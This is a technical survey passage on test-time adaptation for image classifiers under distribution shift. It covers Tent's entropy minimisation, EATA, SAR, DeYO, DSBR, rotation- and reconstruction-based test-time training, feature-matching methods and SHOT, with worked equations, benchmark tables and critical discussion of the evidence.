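A network that recomputes its normalisation statistics for each batch corrects for the shift in that batch but carries nothing over to the next. This makes the method safe when conditions change suddenly, since one bad batch can't affect the next. But the method doesn't improve with experience, and on a single image it helps only if the network blends the image's statistics with those stored from the source data.

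Nado and colleagues computed the statistics from the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches. Performance was only marginally worse than when recomputing them for each batch. By the definition used here, this is learned adjustment, because a stored change made from some target images improves results on others. However, the network has learned only two numbers per channel that describe the new images, and nothing new about the classes.

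A network that has stored good statistics can classify single images and is unaffected by the order in which classes later appear, but a first batch of only gulls would spoil every later prediction. Stored statistics also go out of date, as the threshold of 4 does once the haze lifts. A running average with $m=0.05$, the value Zhao and colleagues used on CIFAR-100-C, would take about 14 batches to move that threshold halfway from 4 back to 2.

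## Minimising the entropy of predictions

Recomputing the normalisation statistics leaves each channel's learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ unchanged. Tent also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on the target data, using the entropy of the model's own predictions as the loss. Many later adaptation methods use the same loss, although researchers still disagree about why it works.

### Tent step by step

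Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are right more often, and because stronger corruption makes predictions less confident. Before adaptation, Tent collects $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from every normalisation layer. Together they make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Tent freezes all the other weights and discards the stored means and variances. It then repeats these steps for each batch of $B$ images:

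1. Run the images through the network, normalising with the batch's own statistics.
2. Output the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_B$.
3. Compute the average entropy, $L=\frac1B\sum_i H(p_i)$.
4. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce $L$, and keep the new values.

Online Tent predicts each batch before updating the model on it, so each batch benefits only from updates made on earlier batches. The first batch gets the same predictions as it would from recomputed statistics alone. An offline version adapts to the whole test set and then predicts all of it again. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.9% with recomputed statistics, 44.0% with online Tent and 42.3% with offline Tent.

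Tent's gain over recomputed statistics could come from adapting to the current batch or from changes that accumulate over many batches. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a refinement of Tent called EATA, also reports an experiment that helps separate the two. It uses an episodic version of Tent that takes one step on a batch, predicts the same batch again and then resets. The table averages the paper's results over the 15 corruptions at severity 5. The recovered shares assume a clean accuracy of 76.1%, the usual figure for this ResNet-50.

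| Method | Error | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 82.0% | 0% |
| Recomputed statistics | 66.5% | 27% |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 69.4% | 22% |
| Tent, online | 57.4% | 42% |
| Tent with EATA's image filters | 51.9% | 52% |

When Tent resets $\gamma$ and $\beta$ after each batch, it does no better than recomputing the normalisation statistics. Its nine-point advantage therefore depends on keeping the changes from one batch to the next, which suggests that the adjustment is learned. More steps per batch might help the episodic version, but one step isn't enough.

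### The gradient of entropy

The effect of a step is easiest to see on the logits $s_k$. Raising one logit raises its own class's probability and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k),$$

where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c=k$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_k} = -\sum_c(\log p_c+1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k+H).$$

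Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of any class with $\log p_k>-H$, or equivalently $p_k>e^{-H}$. The most probable class meets this condition unless all classes with nonzero probability are equally probable.

Take $p=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$, which has an entropy of 0.898. The gradient is

$$\begin{aligned}
-0.6\,(-0.511+0.898) &= -0.232,\\
-0.3\,(-1.204+0.898) &= 0.092,\\
-0.1\,(-2.303+0.898) &= 0.140.
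\end{aligned}$$

A step of size 1 adds 0.232 to the first logit and subtracts 0.092 and 0.140 from the others. After softmax the probabilities are about $(0.677,\,0.245,\,0.078)$, and the entropy has fallen to 0.807. (Tent can't change the logits of one image directly. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which affect every image.)

This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the step raises the first class's probability from 60% to 68% and lowers the second's from 30% to 24% even if the second class is correct. The loss is also zero, its lowest possible value, when the model assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence. Wang and colleagues optimise shared parameters over a batch so that the model can't make each image's prediction certain independently, but it can still assign all the images to one class.

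Whether entropy minimisation helps can depend on where it starts. Suppose the raven and gull classifier keeps its stored statistics and adjusts only its threshold, which starts at 2. Its predictions are uncertain for birds near the threshold, so moving the threshold to where birds are scarcer lowers the entropy.

- If haze adds 1.5 to every brightness, ravens average 1.5 and gulls 5.5. The threshold is just above the ravens' average, so moving up takes it away from most of the ravens. It settles at 3.5, midway between the species, and accuracy rises from 85% to 97.7%.
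- If haze adds 2.5, ravens average 2.5 and gulls 6.5. The threshold is now just below the ravens' average, and birds become scarcer in the downward direction. It keeps moving down until every bird counts as a gull, and accuracy falls from 65% to 50%.

Wang and colleagues' results on digits fit this pattern. A model trained on house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced it to 10.0%. A model trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on house numbers, and Tent increased it.

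### Learning from wrong predictions

If entropy minimisation works by reinforcing confident, correct predictions, it should fail when there are none. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They held out some images for evaluation and removed from the rest every image the model initially classified correctly (45% of the dataset). Tent then adapted the model on the remaining misclassified images for up to 1,000 iterations.

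Accuracy on the held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used all the images. Removing every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses still left a gain of 7.88 points. The images removed in the main experiment had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole dataset, so Tent was adapting without the model's most confident examples as well as without its correct ones.

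A wrong prediction can still lead to a useful update because the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply to every image. If noise makes the model confuse two breeds of terrier, an update towards the wrong breed may still move the image's features closer to those of clean dog images, and it will also move the features of other noisy images. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that correct pseudo-labels aren't essential.

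The gain on held-out images is also good evidence of learned adjustment. Recomputed statistics probably don't account for the gain, because the model's 45% accuracy before adaptation probably already included their effect. In the EATA experiments, the frozen ResNet-50 was only 27.6% accurate on the same corruption.

### Two phases

Press and colleagues also ran Tent for 50,000 iterations on three collections of synthetic corruptions. Accuracy typically rose and then fell, with the turning point depending on the dataset. To see what changed, they examined the *embeddings*, or feature vectors, that the network produced for images from 16 groups of ImageNet classes.

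Their measure of clustering was the *silhouette score*. If $a$ is an image's average distance to others in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated. The researchers found the clusters with *k-means*, a standard algorithm that uses no labels. They then paired each cluster centre with the average embedding of a class of clean images, choosing the pairs to minimise the average distance. They call this minimum average the *shift distance*.

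In the first phase, the test images formed tighter clusters that stayed close to the clean classes. Datasets with larger increases in silhouette score tended to have larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters drifted away from the clean classes, and accuracy tended to fall more when they drifted further (a correlation of −0.79).

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so tight clusters alone don't make a model accurate. The clusters also need to stay where the classifier can label them correctly. These correlations don't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, since collapse could produce both. The second phase may not always occur. Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent didn't lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images.

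### Entropy minimisation as clustering

Lin, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View*, compare Tent to k-means. K-means alternates between assigning each point $z_i$ to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points:

$$y_i\leftarrow\arg\min_k\lVert z_i-c_k\rVert^2, \qquad c_k\leftarrow\operatorname{mean}\{z_i:y_i=k\}.$$

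Tent's forward pass gives each image a most probable class, like the assignment step in k-means. The gradient step then makes that class more probable, as k-means moves a centre towards the points assigned to it. An image's most probable class can still change, because each gradient step averages the gradients of many images.

The analogy explains several of Tent's weaknesses. K-means is sensitive to its initial centres, to outliers and to small batches, and entropy minimisation has similar problems. But k-means moves the centres and keeps the points still, while Tent does roughly the reverse, moving the images' features and keeping the final classifier fixed. Press and colleagues make a related comparison with expectation-maximisation, a more general clustering algorithm, and illustrate the difference with a small simulation in which the points can move. When the centres were well placed,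 the points gathered in the right clusters. When the centres were displaced, the points clustered well at first, but those from different classes later mixed.

Lin and colleagues also use their clustering account to explain why Tent fails with one image per batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was then 0.1%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model and 39.5% for Tent with batches of 20. This is weak evidence for the account, because the networks used batch normalisation, which by itself fails on single images. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, ran Tent one image at a time on a vision transformer with layer normalisation, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 47.7%, so a single image is enough for a useful entropy step in some networks.

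### Classes that merge before adaptation

Press and colleagues traced failure to drift during adaptation. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that the cause can arise before adaptation starts. Distribution shift may push images of one class across a fixed decision boundary and into another class's cluster, so that the model predicts some classes too often, which they call *prediction bias*. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster and more images cross the boundary, so the next step starts from an even more biased model.

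They measured how often a ResNet-50 with group normalisation predicted particular classes. The Camelyon17 rows are for a model trained on tissue slides from hospital 2.

| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
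| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The frozen model already labelled a quarter of the foggy images as geysers, perhaps because fog resembles steam. Entropy minimisation then gave nearly all the others the same label. At hospital 4, however, entropy minimisation reduced the bias. This matches the bird example, where adaptation went wrong only once more than half the ravens had crossed the threshold. It may also explain why, in Niu and colleagues' 2023 study, Tent harmed a group-normalised ResNet-50 on severe Gaussian noise but helped a batch-normalised one. Recomputed batch statistics can undo some of the displacement before the entropy step begins.

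Nielen and colleagues tested their account by correcting the bias. Their method, DSBR, keeps a running estimate $\hat P(k)$ of how often the model predicts each of the $K$ classes, and divides an image's loss by the estimate for its predicted class:

$$L=\frac1B\sum_i\frac{H(p_i)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}.$$

If geysers make up 25.5% of predictions among 1,000 classes, each image predicted to be a geyser gets a weight of about 0.004. An image predicted to be in a class with the average share of 0.1% gets a weight of 1.

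On Camelyon17, averaged over all pairs of hospitals, the frozen ResNet scored 87.4%, Tent 87.9% and DSBR 96.5%. Tent worked on some pairs but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on many others. DSBR had no such failures. Its nine-point gain over the frozen ResNet is unusually clear evidence of learned adjustment, because the researchers measured accuracy on images not used for adaptation and group normalisation uses no batch statistics.

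DSBR assumes that the classes are about equally common, so it can help less when they are not. On an ImageNet-C stream sorted by class, its default version raised a vision transformer's accuracy only from 39.8% to 42.2%, while Tent reached 53.0%. With a slower running average, which covers more classes, DSBR reached 56.2%.

### Misalignment with the classifier

Another recent account starts from *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather around their mean, and that mean points in the same direction as the classifier's weights for the class. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this to single images, because a model at test time has no labels from which to compute class means. For an image with features $h_i$, they measure the distance to the weights $w_j$ of class $j$ as

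$$d_{ij}=\left\lVert\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}-\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert}\right\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta_{ij}},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular. During training, an image's distance to its correct class shrinks towards zero. Under corruption, misclassified images lie far from the correct class's weights and closer to those of a wrong class, and the gap widens as the corruption becomes more severe.

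Chen and colleagues conclude that this misalignment is the main cause of lost accuracy, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A linear classifier picks a class largely by how well the features line up with its weights, so the features of a misclassified image will usually be closer to the wrong class almost by definition. Their account describes where the features move, but not why fog moves them towards the geyser class in particular.

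NCTTA uses a different loss. The method scores each class by mixing the model's probability with a second probability based on $d_{ij}$, then pulls the image's features towards the weights of the highest-scoring classes and away from the rest. Using several target classes makes it less dependent on a single pseudo-label that may be wrong.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, a frozen vision transformer scored 38.9%, Tent 51.9%, EATA 63.9% and NCTTA 66.5%. Alignment accounts for only part of NCTTA's lead of more than 14 points over Tent, because NCTTA also uses an entropy filter and confidence weights from earlier methods. In an ablation without those additions, replacing entropy with the alignment loss improved on Tent by only two points.

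### EATA: removing uncertain and redundant images

Several repairs keep the entropy loss but change which images contribute to it. EATA skips any image whose entropy exceeds a threshold $E_0$ and gives the rest a weight of

$$e^{E_0-H(p_i)}.$$

Niu and colleagues set $E_0$ to 40% of the maximum entropy, or 2.76 for 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets 0. They reason that very uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients.

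A second filter removes redundant images. EATA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's recent predictions and uses an image only if its own prediction differs enough from that average:

$$\cos(p_i,m)<\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon=0.05$ on ImageNet. The purpose is to save computation on images that would produce similar gradients. It may also slow collapse, because once geysers dominate the average, the filter will tend to reject further predictions of geyser. (EATA also includes a penalty that keeps important weights near their original values.)

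On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter and weights reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and the redundancy filter reduced it to 65.0%. The number of images requiring a gradient fell from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121.

Press and colleagues found that removing many low-entropy images had little effect on Tent's gain. This may be consistent with the results above, since a model may be able to learn from uncertain images and still learn better without them. The benefit of the entropy filter and weights also depends on severity. At severity 3, which Press and colleagues used, they reduced the error only from 45.3% to 43.0%.

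### SAR: taking steps that tolerate noise

When a group-normalised network collapsed in Niu and colleagues' 2023 study, the size of its gradient suddenly rose, then fell almost to zero as the model settled on a single class. Limiting the size of the gradient was difficult because the right limit varied between models and corruptions. If the limit was too low, the model couldn't learn usefully, and if it was too high, the model still collapsed.

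Their method, SAR, uses EATA's entropy threshold and adds a *sharpness-aware* step. It first finds a small change to the parameters that would increase the entropy $E$ as much as possible. It then computes the gradient at that worse point and applies it to the original parameters:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla E(\theta+\hat\epsilon).$$

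SAR favours flat regions of the entropy loss, where a noisy update changes the entropy only slightly. But a collapsed model is also in a flat region, since its gradient is close to zero. SAR therefore also resets the model when its average entropy is low enough to suggest collapse.

The table shows how accuracy changed as Niu and colleagues added each part, using ImageNet-C images at severity 5 sorted by class.

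| Method | ResNet, fog | ResNet, elastic stretching | ResNet, average | Transformer, snow | Transformer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 33.6 | 18.7 | 30.6 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Entropy minimisation | 2.6 | 8.2 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 47.6 |
| With entropy filter | 2.4 | 8.3 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 53.1 |
| With sharpness-aware step | 49.3 | 9.2 | 37.0 | 19.7 | 54.5 |
| With resets | 49.0 | 9.2 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 58.2 |

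The entropy filter did not stop the ResNet from collapsing in fog, probably because many of its wrong predictions were confident. The sharpness-aware step prevented that collapse, but the transformer still needed resets on snow. Under elastic stretching, the ResNet adapted with SAR remained far below the frozen baseline. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) later extended SAR with penalties on the features to stop them from collapsing.

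### DeYO: destroying the object's shape

A confident prediction can rest on the wrong evidence. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that adapting even on images with extremely low entropy can reduce accuracy, because entropy doesn't reveal which features the model used. Its method, DeYO, also checks whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. It makes a copy $x'$ in which the shape is no longer recognisable, for instance by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ falls:

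$$p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x').$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a picture shows a gull. If shuffling reduces this to 30%, shape mattered, and DeYO can use the image. If the model remains 85% sure, it was probably relying on the colour of the sea, so DeYO leaves the image out.

Chen and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, support this idea. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the frozen model scored 70.9%. Recomputing the statistics reduced this to 61.8%, and Tent, EATA and SAR all scored below 64%. DeYO reached 75.7%.

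The test is less suitable where the label depends on texture or fine detail. In Nielen and colleagues' tissue-slide experiments, DeYO raised a ResNet's accuracy from 87.4% to 92.7% on Camelyon17 but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on Histopantum, which covers tumours from four organs. They couldn't apply DeYO to three-dimensional brain scans because its alterations work only on two-dimensional images.

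## Training on a second task or on feature targets at test time

Entropy minimisation trains on the model's own predictions, which become less reliable as the shift gets more severe. Test-time training instead uses a second task that needs no human labels, such as the rotation task described earlier. A related group of methods stores a summary of the source features and pulls the target features towards it. Most of these methods need something from source training that Tent does not, which makes fair comparison harder.

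### One encoder with two heads

Sun and colleagues split their network partway through. The earlier layers, with parameters $\theta_e$, form an *encoder* that supplies features to two *heads*, or sets of later layers. The main head $\theta_m$ predicts the object's class. The second head $\theta_s$ predicts the image's rotation. Before deployment, the network trains on both tasks together, using source images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

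$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\big].$$

For an unlabelled test image $x$, the system can compute the rotation loss $\ell_s$ but not the main loss $\ell_m$. It therefore takes a few gradient steps towards

$$\theta_e(x)=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ell_s(x;\theta_e,\theta_s)$$

and then classifies the image with the updated encoder and the original main head.

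In 2019, Sun and colleagues compared test-time training with the same jointly trained network with its weights fixed. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the online version often reduced the error by more than 10 percentage points and never raised it by more than 0.2. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to match the original CIFAR-10. The error there was 17.4% for a plain network, 16.7% for the fixed jointly trained network and 15.9% for standard test-time training. Nearly half of the improvement over the plain network therefore came from joint training, not from adapting at test time. The jointly trained network's error on the original test images was 8.1%, so test-time training recovered only 9% of the accuracy that network lost on the new photographs.

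The online version also shows signs of learned adjustment. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was still rising towards the end of a shuffled stream of 50,000 images with the same corruption. Since the method took one step per image throughout, the changes stored from earlier images must have helped it do better on later ones.

### When the gradients agree

A step on the rotation loss helps classification only if it also lowers the main loss. Let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

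$$\ell_m(\theta_e-\eta g_s)\approx\ell_m(\theta_e)-\eta\,g_m\cdot g_s.$$

The main loss falls if the dot product is positive, that is, if the gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the encoder has only two parameters, with $g_m=(2,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The table compares two possible rotation gradients.

| Rotation gradient $g_s$ | $g_m\cdot g_s$ | Change in rotation loss | Change in main loss |
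|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| $(-1,1)$ | −1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The rotation loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second step makes classification worse. Computing $g_m$ would show this, but that requires the correct label.

Sun and colleagues prove an exact version for a main loss that is convex and $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If neither gradient is longer than $G$ and their dot product exceeds some $\epsilon>0$, then one step with $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ is certain to lower the main loss on that image. The proof idea is that smoothness limits how far the approximation above can be wrong:

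$$\ell_m(\theta_e-\eta g_s)\le\ell_m(\theta_e)-\eta\,g_m\cdot g_s+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_s\rVert^2.$$

In the first row of the table, where $\beta=10$, any step with $\eta$ below 0.3 is safe, but a larger one might overshoot. The theorem concerns the loss, so even a successful step may leave the predicted class unchanged.

Neural networks aren't convex, but the condition described them well in practice. Sun and colleagues used the true labels to compute both gradients on 75 test sets, one for each corruption and severity. The average dot product of the two gradients had a correlation with improvement of 0.93 for the standard method and 0.89 for the online one.

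The rotation task can also be too easy or impossible, and then its gradient carries little useful information. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which made the rotation easy to predict. Others showed a plane in open sky, and even a person often couldn't tell which way was up.

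### From rotation to masked reconstruction

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* replaces rotation with a task that suits more kinds of image. The method divides an image into patches, hides 75% of them and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. With $f$ as the encoder and $g$ as the head that reconstructs the image, the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches:

$$\ell_s(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\big\lVert g\big(f(\operatorname{mask}(x))\big)_j-x_j\big\rVert^2,$$

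where $M$ is the set of hidden patches. For each test image, the method takes 20 gradient steps with many random masks, classifies the unmasked image and resets.

The researchers started from a large vision transformer already trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, and froze this encoder while training the classification head. Fine-tuning the encoder for classification worked poorly with test-time training, because the reconstruction steps then destroyed features that the classification head used.

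Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3% on ImageNet-C, averaged over its 15 corruptions at severity 5. It also rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R. All of these gains are compensation, since the model resets after every image. Part of the ImageNet-C gain makes up for the frozen encoder, because a fine-tuned model with no adaptation averaged 34.4%. Gains were only 0.2 to 1.2 points on a century of school yearbook portraits, where a model trained on older photographs classified gender in the most recent quarter.

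Reconstruction also helped on classes photographed from above, which look much the same at any angle. Rotation training reduced accuracy on these classes. Even with its weights fixed, the newer model beat the published results of the 2019 rotation-based test-time training method on every corruption except contrast, because its network was larger and better pretrained.

Later work has tried to reduce the conflict between the two tasks. In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) train two separate encoders on the source images. One is supervised with labels, and the other uses *contrastive learning*, which gives two altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. They then train the contrastive encoder to match the supervised encoder's features and attach the supervised encoder's classifier, which they freeze. At test time, they update the contrastive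 encoder using only the contrastive loss.

On CIFAR-10-C this raised accuracy from 66.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 87.4%. The aligned encoder already scored between 69.6% and 71.7% before any adaptation, depending on one training setting, so about 4 to 6 of the 21 points come from robustness gained in source training. Compared with the encoder before adaptation, the method recovers 62% to 67% of the lost accuracy.

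### Pulling features towards stored summaries

TTT++, a method from 2021, combines contrastive learning with a second loss that compares target features with stored source statistics. Before deployment, it records the mean $\mu_S$ and covariance $\Sigma_S$ of the source features. At test time it estimates the same quantities from recent target images and trains the encoder to reduce

$$\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S\rVert_F^2.$$

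This is essentially CORAL's penalty, with stored numbers in place of data from one of the two domains. Like CORAL, it is weaker when class frequencies differ between the domains.

Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, match each class separately as well. Their method, *anchored clustering* (TTAC), stores a mean and covariance for every class $k$. It then works as follows:

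1. Assign a pseudo-label to each target image.
2. Set aside images whose predictions are unconfident or have changed too much over time.
3. Use the rest to update a running mean and covariance for each class.
4. Train the encoder to bring these statistics closer to the stored ones.

The loss for the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, summed over the classes:

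$$\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_{S,k},\Sigma_{S,k})\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\mu_{T,k},\Sigma_{T,k})\big).$$

A further term of the same kind aligns the features of all images together, including those that the filters rejected.

The raven and gull example shows how adaptation can still work when some pseudo-labels are wrong. When haze adds 2 to every brightness, half the ravens get the label "gull". The images labelled "raven" then average 1.2, up from the stored average of 0, and those labelled "gull" average 4.9, up from 4. Both increases are smaller than the true shift of 2, but they still lead the encoder to be adjusted in the right direction.

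On CIFAR-10-C, matching classes without the filters gave an error of 14.3%, and adding the filters reduced it to 11.3%. Aligning all the features together, without matching classes, gave 11.7%. The full method uses both comparisons and reached 10.9%, so aligning all the features together, the simpler of the two, provides much of its benefit.

### SHOT

SHOT, short for source hypothesis transfer, needs no stored statistics. It freezes the source classifier and trains the encoder to produce features that this classifier can separate. Its *information maximisation* loss is

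$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B H(p_i)-H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B p_i.$$

The first term is the entropy loss that Tent uses. The second lowers the loss when predictions vary across the batch. If a model assigns every image to one class with complete confidence, both terms are zero. If it is equally confident but divides the images evenly among $K$ classes, the loss falls to $-\log K$, so collapsing to one class no longer minimizes it.

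In the earlier example where haze added 2.5 to every brightness and entropy minimisation collapsed, the classifier initially labelled about 85% of the birds as gulls. The variety term favours more equal shares, so it outweighs the entropy term and moves the threshold up until it settles at 4.5, where accuracy is 97.7%. But the same term does harm when the classes really are unequal. If nine in ten birds were ravens, it would push the classifier to call some ravens gulls.

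SHOT also trains on pseudo-labels, which it computes from the target features. It finds a centre for each class, weighting every image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class, and then gives each image the label of the nearest centre. An image just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary can still get the right label if its features lie in the right cluster.

### Comparing methods that need different things

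Published comparisons have often mixed methods with different requirements. Su, Xu and Jia group methods by whether they change source training and whether they make several passes over the test set before giving final predictions. The table shows their percentage errors at the highest severity. "Summaries" are means and covariances of source features.

| Method | Needs besides the source classifier | CIFAR-10-C, one pass | CIFAR-10-C, several passes | CIFAR-100-C, one pass | CIFAR-100-C, several passes |
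|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Nothing | 29.2 | – | 60.3 | – |
| Recomputed statistics | Nothing | 15.5 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Tent | Nothing | 14.3 | 12.6 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| SHOT | Nothing | 14.0 | 14.7 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Rotation training | Second head | – | 14.3 | – | 40.4 |
| TTT++, feature matching only | Summaries | 13.7 | – | 40.3 | – |
| TTT++ | Summaries, second head | 13.0 | 9.8 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
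| Anchored clustering | Summaries for each class and overall | 10.9 | 9.4 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| Anchored clustering with contrastive learning | The same, plus a second head | 10.7 | 8.5 | 34.8 | 30.6 |

Rotation training with several passes does no better on CIFAR-10-C than Tent does with one, even though it also requires special source training. TTT++ beats Tent by 1.3 points when both make a single pass, and by 4.5 points when TTT++ makes several passes and Tent makes one.

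Most of anchored clustering's lead over Tent comes from the stored summaries. Su, Xu and Jia also tested a version that uses no source statistics and approximates the class centres from the classifier's weights. Its one-pass error on CIFAR-10-C was 13.7%, and the lead over Tent shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5.

The summaries can be large, although Su, Xu and Jia describe them as lightweight. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Storing one matrix per class would take 21 million numbers for ten classes, close to the number of weights in the network, and 2.1 billion for ImageNet's 1,000 classes unless the matrices were simplified. Niu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that the summaries are also unavailable for many models from other developers.

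Results also depend on whether a method can store test images. On ImageNet-C, SHOT had an average error of 51.6% and anchored clustering 50.1%, compared with 56.9% for Tent, but all the methods in this comparison could keep a queue of 4,096 recent images and train on them repeatedly. For the snow corruption, removing the queue raised SHOT's error from 46.1% to 51.5%, above Tent's 48.4%. Training on the queue is also slow. On CIFAR-10-C, anchored clustering with four passes over the queue took 0.15 seconds per image, about 50 times as long as running the frozen model.

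The ranking changes again when the shift isn't a corruption. VisDA-C tests whether a model trained on synthetic images can classify real photographs. With several passes, SHOT reduced the average error across classes from 65.2% to 25.0%, while Tent reduced it to 45.2%. Tent misclassified nearly 99% of the trucks, about as many as the frozen model. Updating the whole encoder may matter more when objects look different in many ways at once, although SHOT's loss and pseudo-labels could also explain the gap.

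Results from different papers are hard to combine even when they use the same dataset. Barbeau and colleagues report an error of 18.5% for TTT++ on CIFAR-10-C, which is higher than either figure in the table. Their own method has an error of 12.6%, 5.9 points lower, but this is no better than anchored clustering's error in the earlier study. The frozen baselines also differ, at 34.0% and 29.2%.

### What theory proves

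The gradient condition explains when a second task helps but doesn't identify any task that meets it. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, calls this account "intuitive but shallow" and instead offers a proof for a simple form of reconstruction.

The proof assumes that the correct output depends on a single direction $u_1$ in the data, the one with the most variance: $y=w\,u_1^\top x$. All other directions have equal variance. A corruption rotates the data by an unknown amount, giving $\tilde x=Rx$. The fixed model still uses $u_1$, which is now the wrong direction. The adapted model mixes the source covariance $\Sigma$ with information from the one test image,

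$$M(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\Sigma+\alpha\,\tilde x\tilde x^\top,$$

and uses the direction of greatest variance in $M(\alpha)$. The theorem states that some $\alpha>0$ gives a lower average error than the fixed model.

The model makes no adjustment for the corruption at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1$ it uses none of the training data, and the direction it selects is that of the test image, so its output depends only on the image's length. The best value lies between the two, but the theorem doesn't specify it. The theorem also applies only when the images are corrupted, because otherwise the fixed model is already exact. It covers linear models that compress their input, which are only loosely similar to a transformer that fills in hidden patches.

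Zhou and colleagues extend the gradient condition from one step to a stream of batches. They assume that, near the source model's parameters, the average test-time loss $\psi$ and the average true loss $\ell$ satisfy

$$\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla\ell\ \ge\ a\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta,$$

where $a>0$ measures how well the gradients align and $\zeta$ allows for some misalignment. If $\zeta=0$, the number of batches needed to bring the excess loss below $\epsilon$ is at least proportional to

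$$\frac{1}{B_{\text{eff}}\,a^2\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $B_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective batch size, which is smaller than the actual batch size when consecutive images are similar. Halving the alignment quadruples the recovery time. Simple gradient descent comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so a more sophisticated optimiser can't help much without a better signal. If $\zeta>0$, some error may remain however long adaptation continues.

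These results rest on the strong assumptions that the test-time loss is bowl-shaped around the source model and that the updates stay in that region. "Excess" loss is measured relative to the parameters that minimise the test-time loss, and those parameters may still classify badly, so a method could recover fully by this measure and still be inaccurate.

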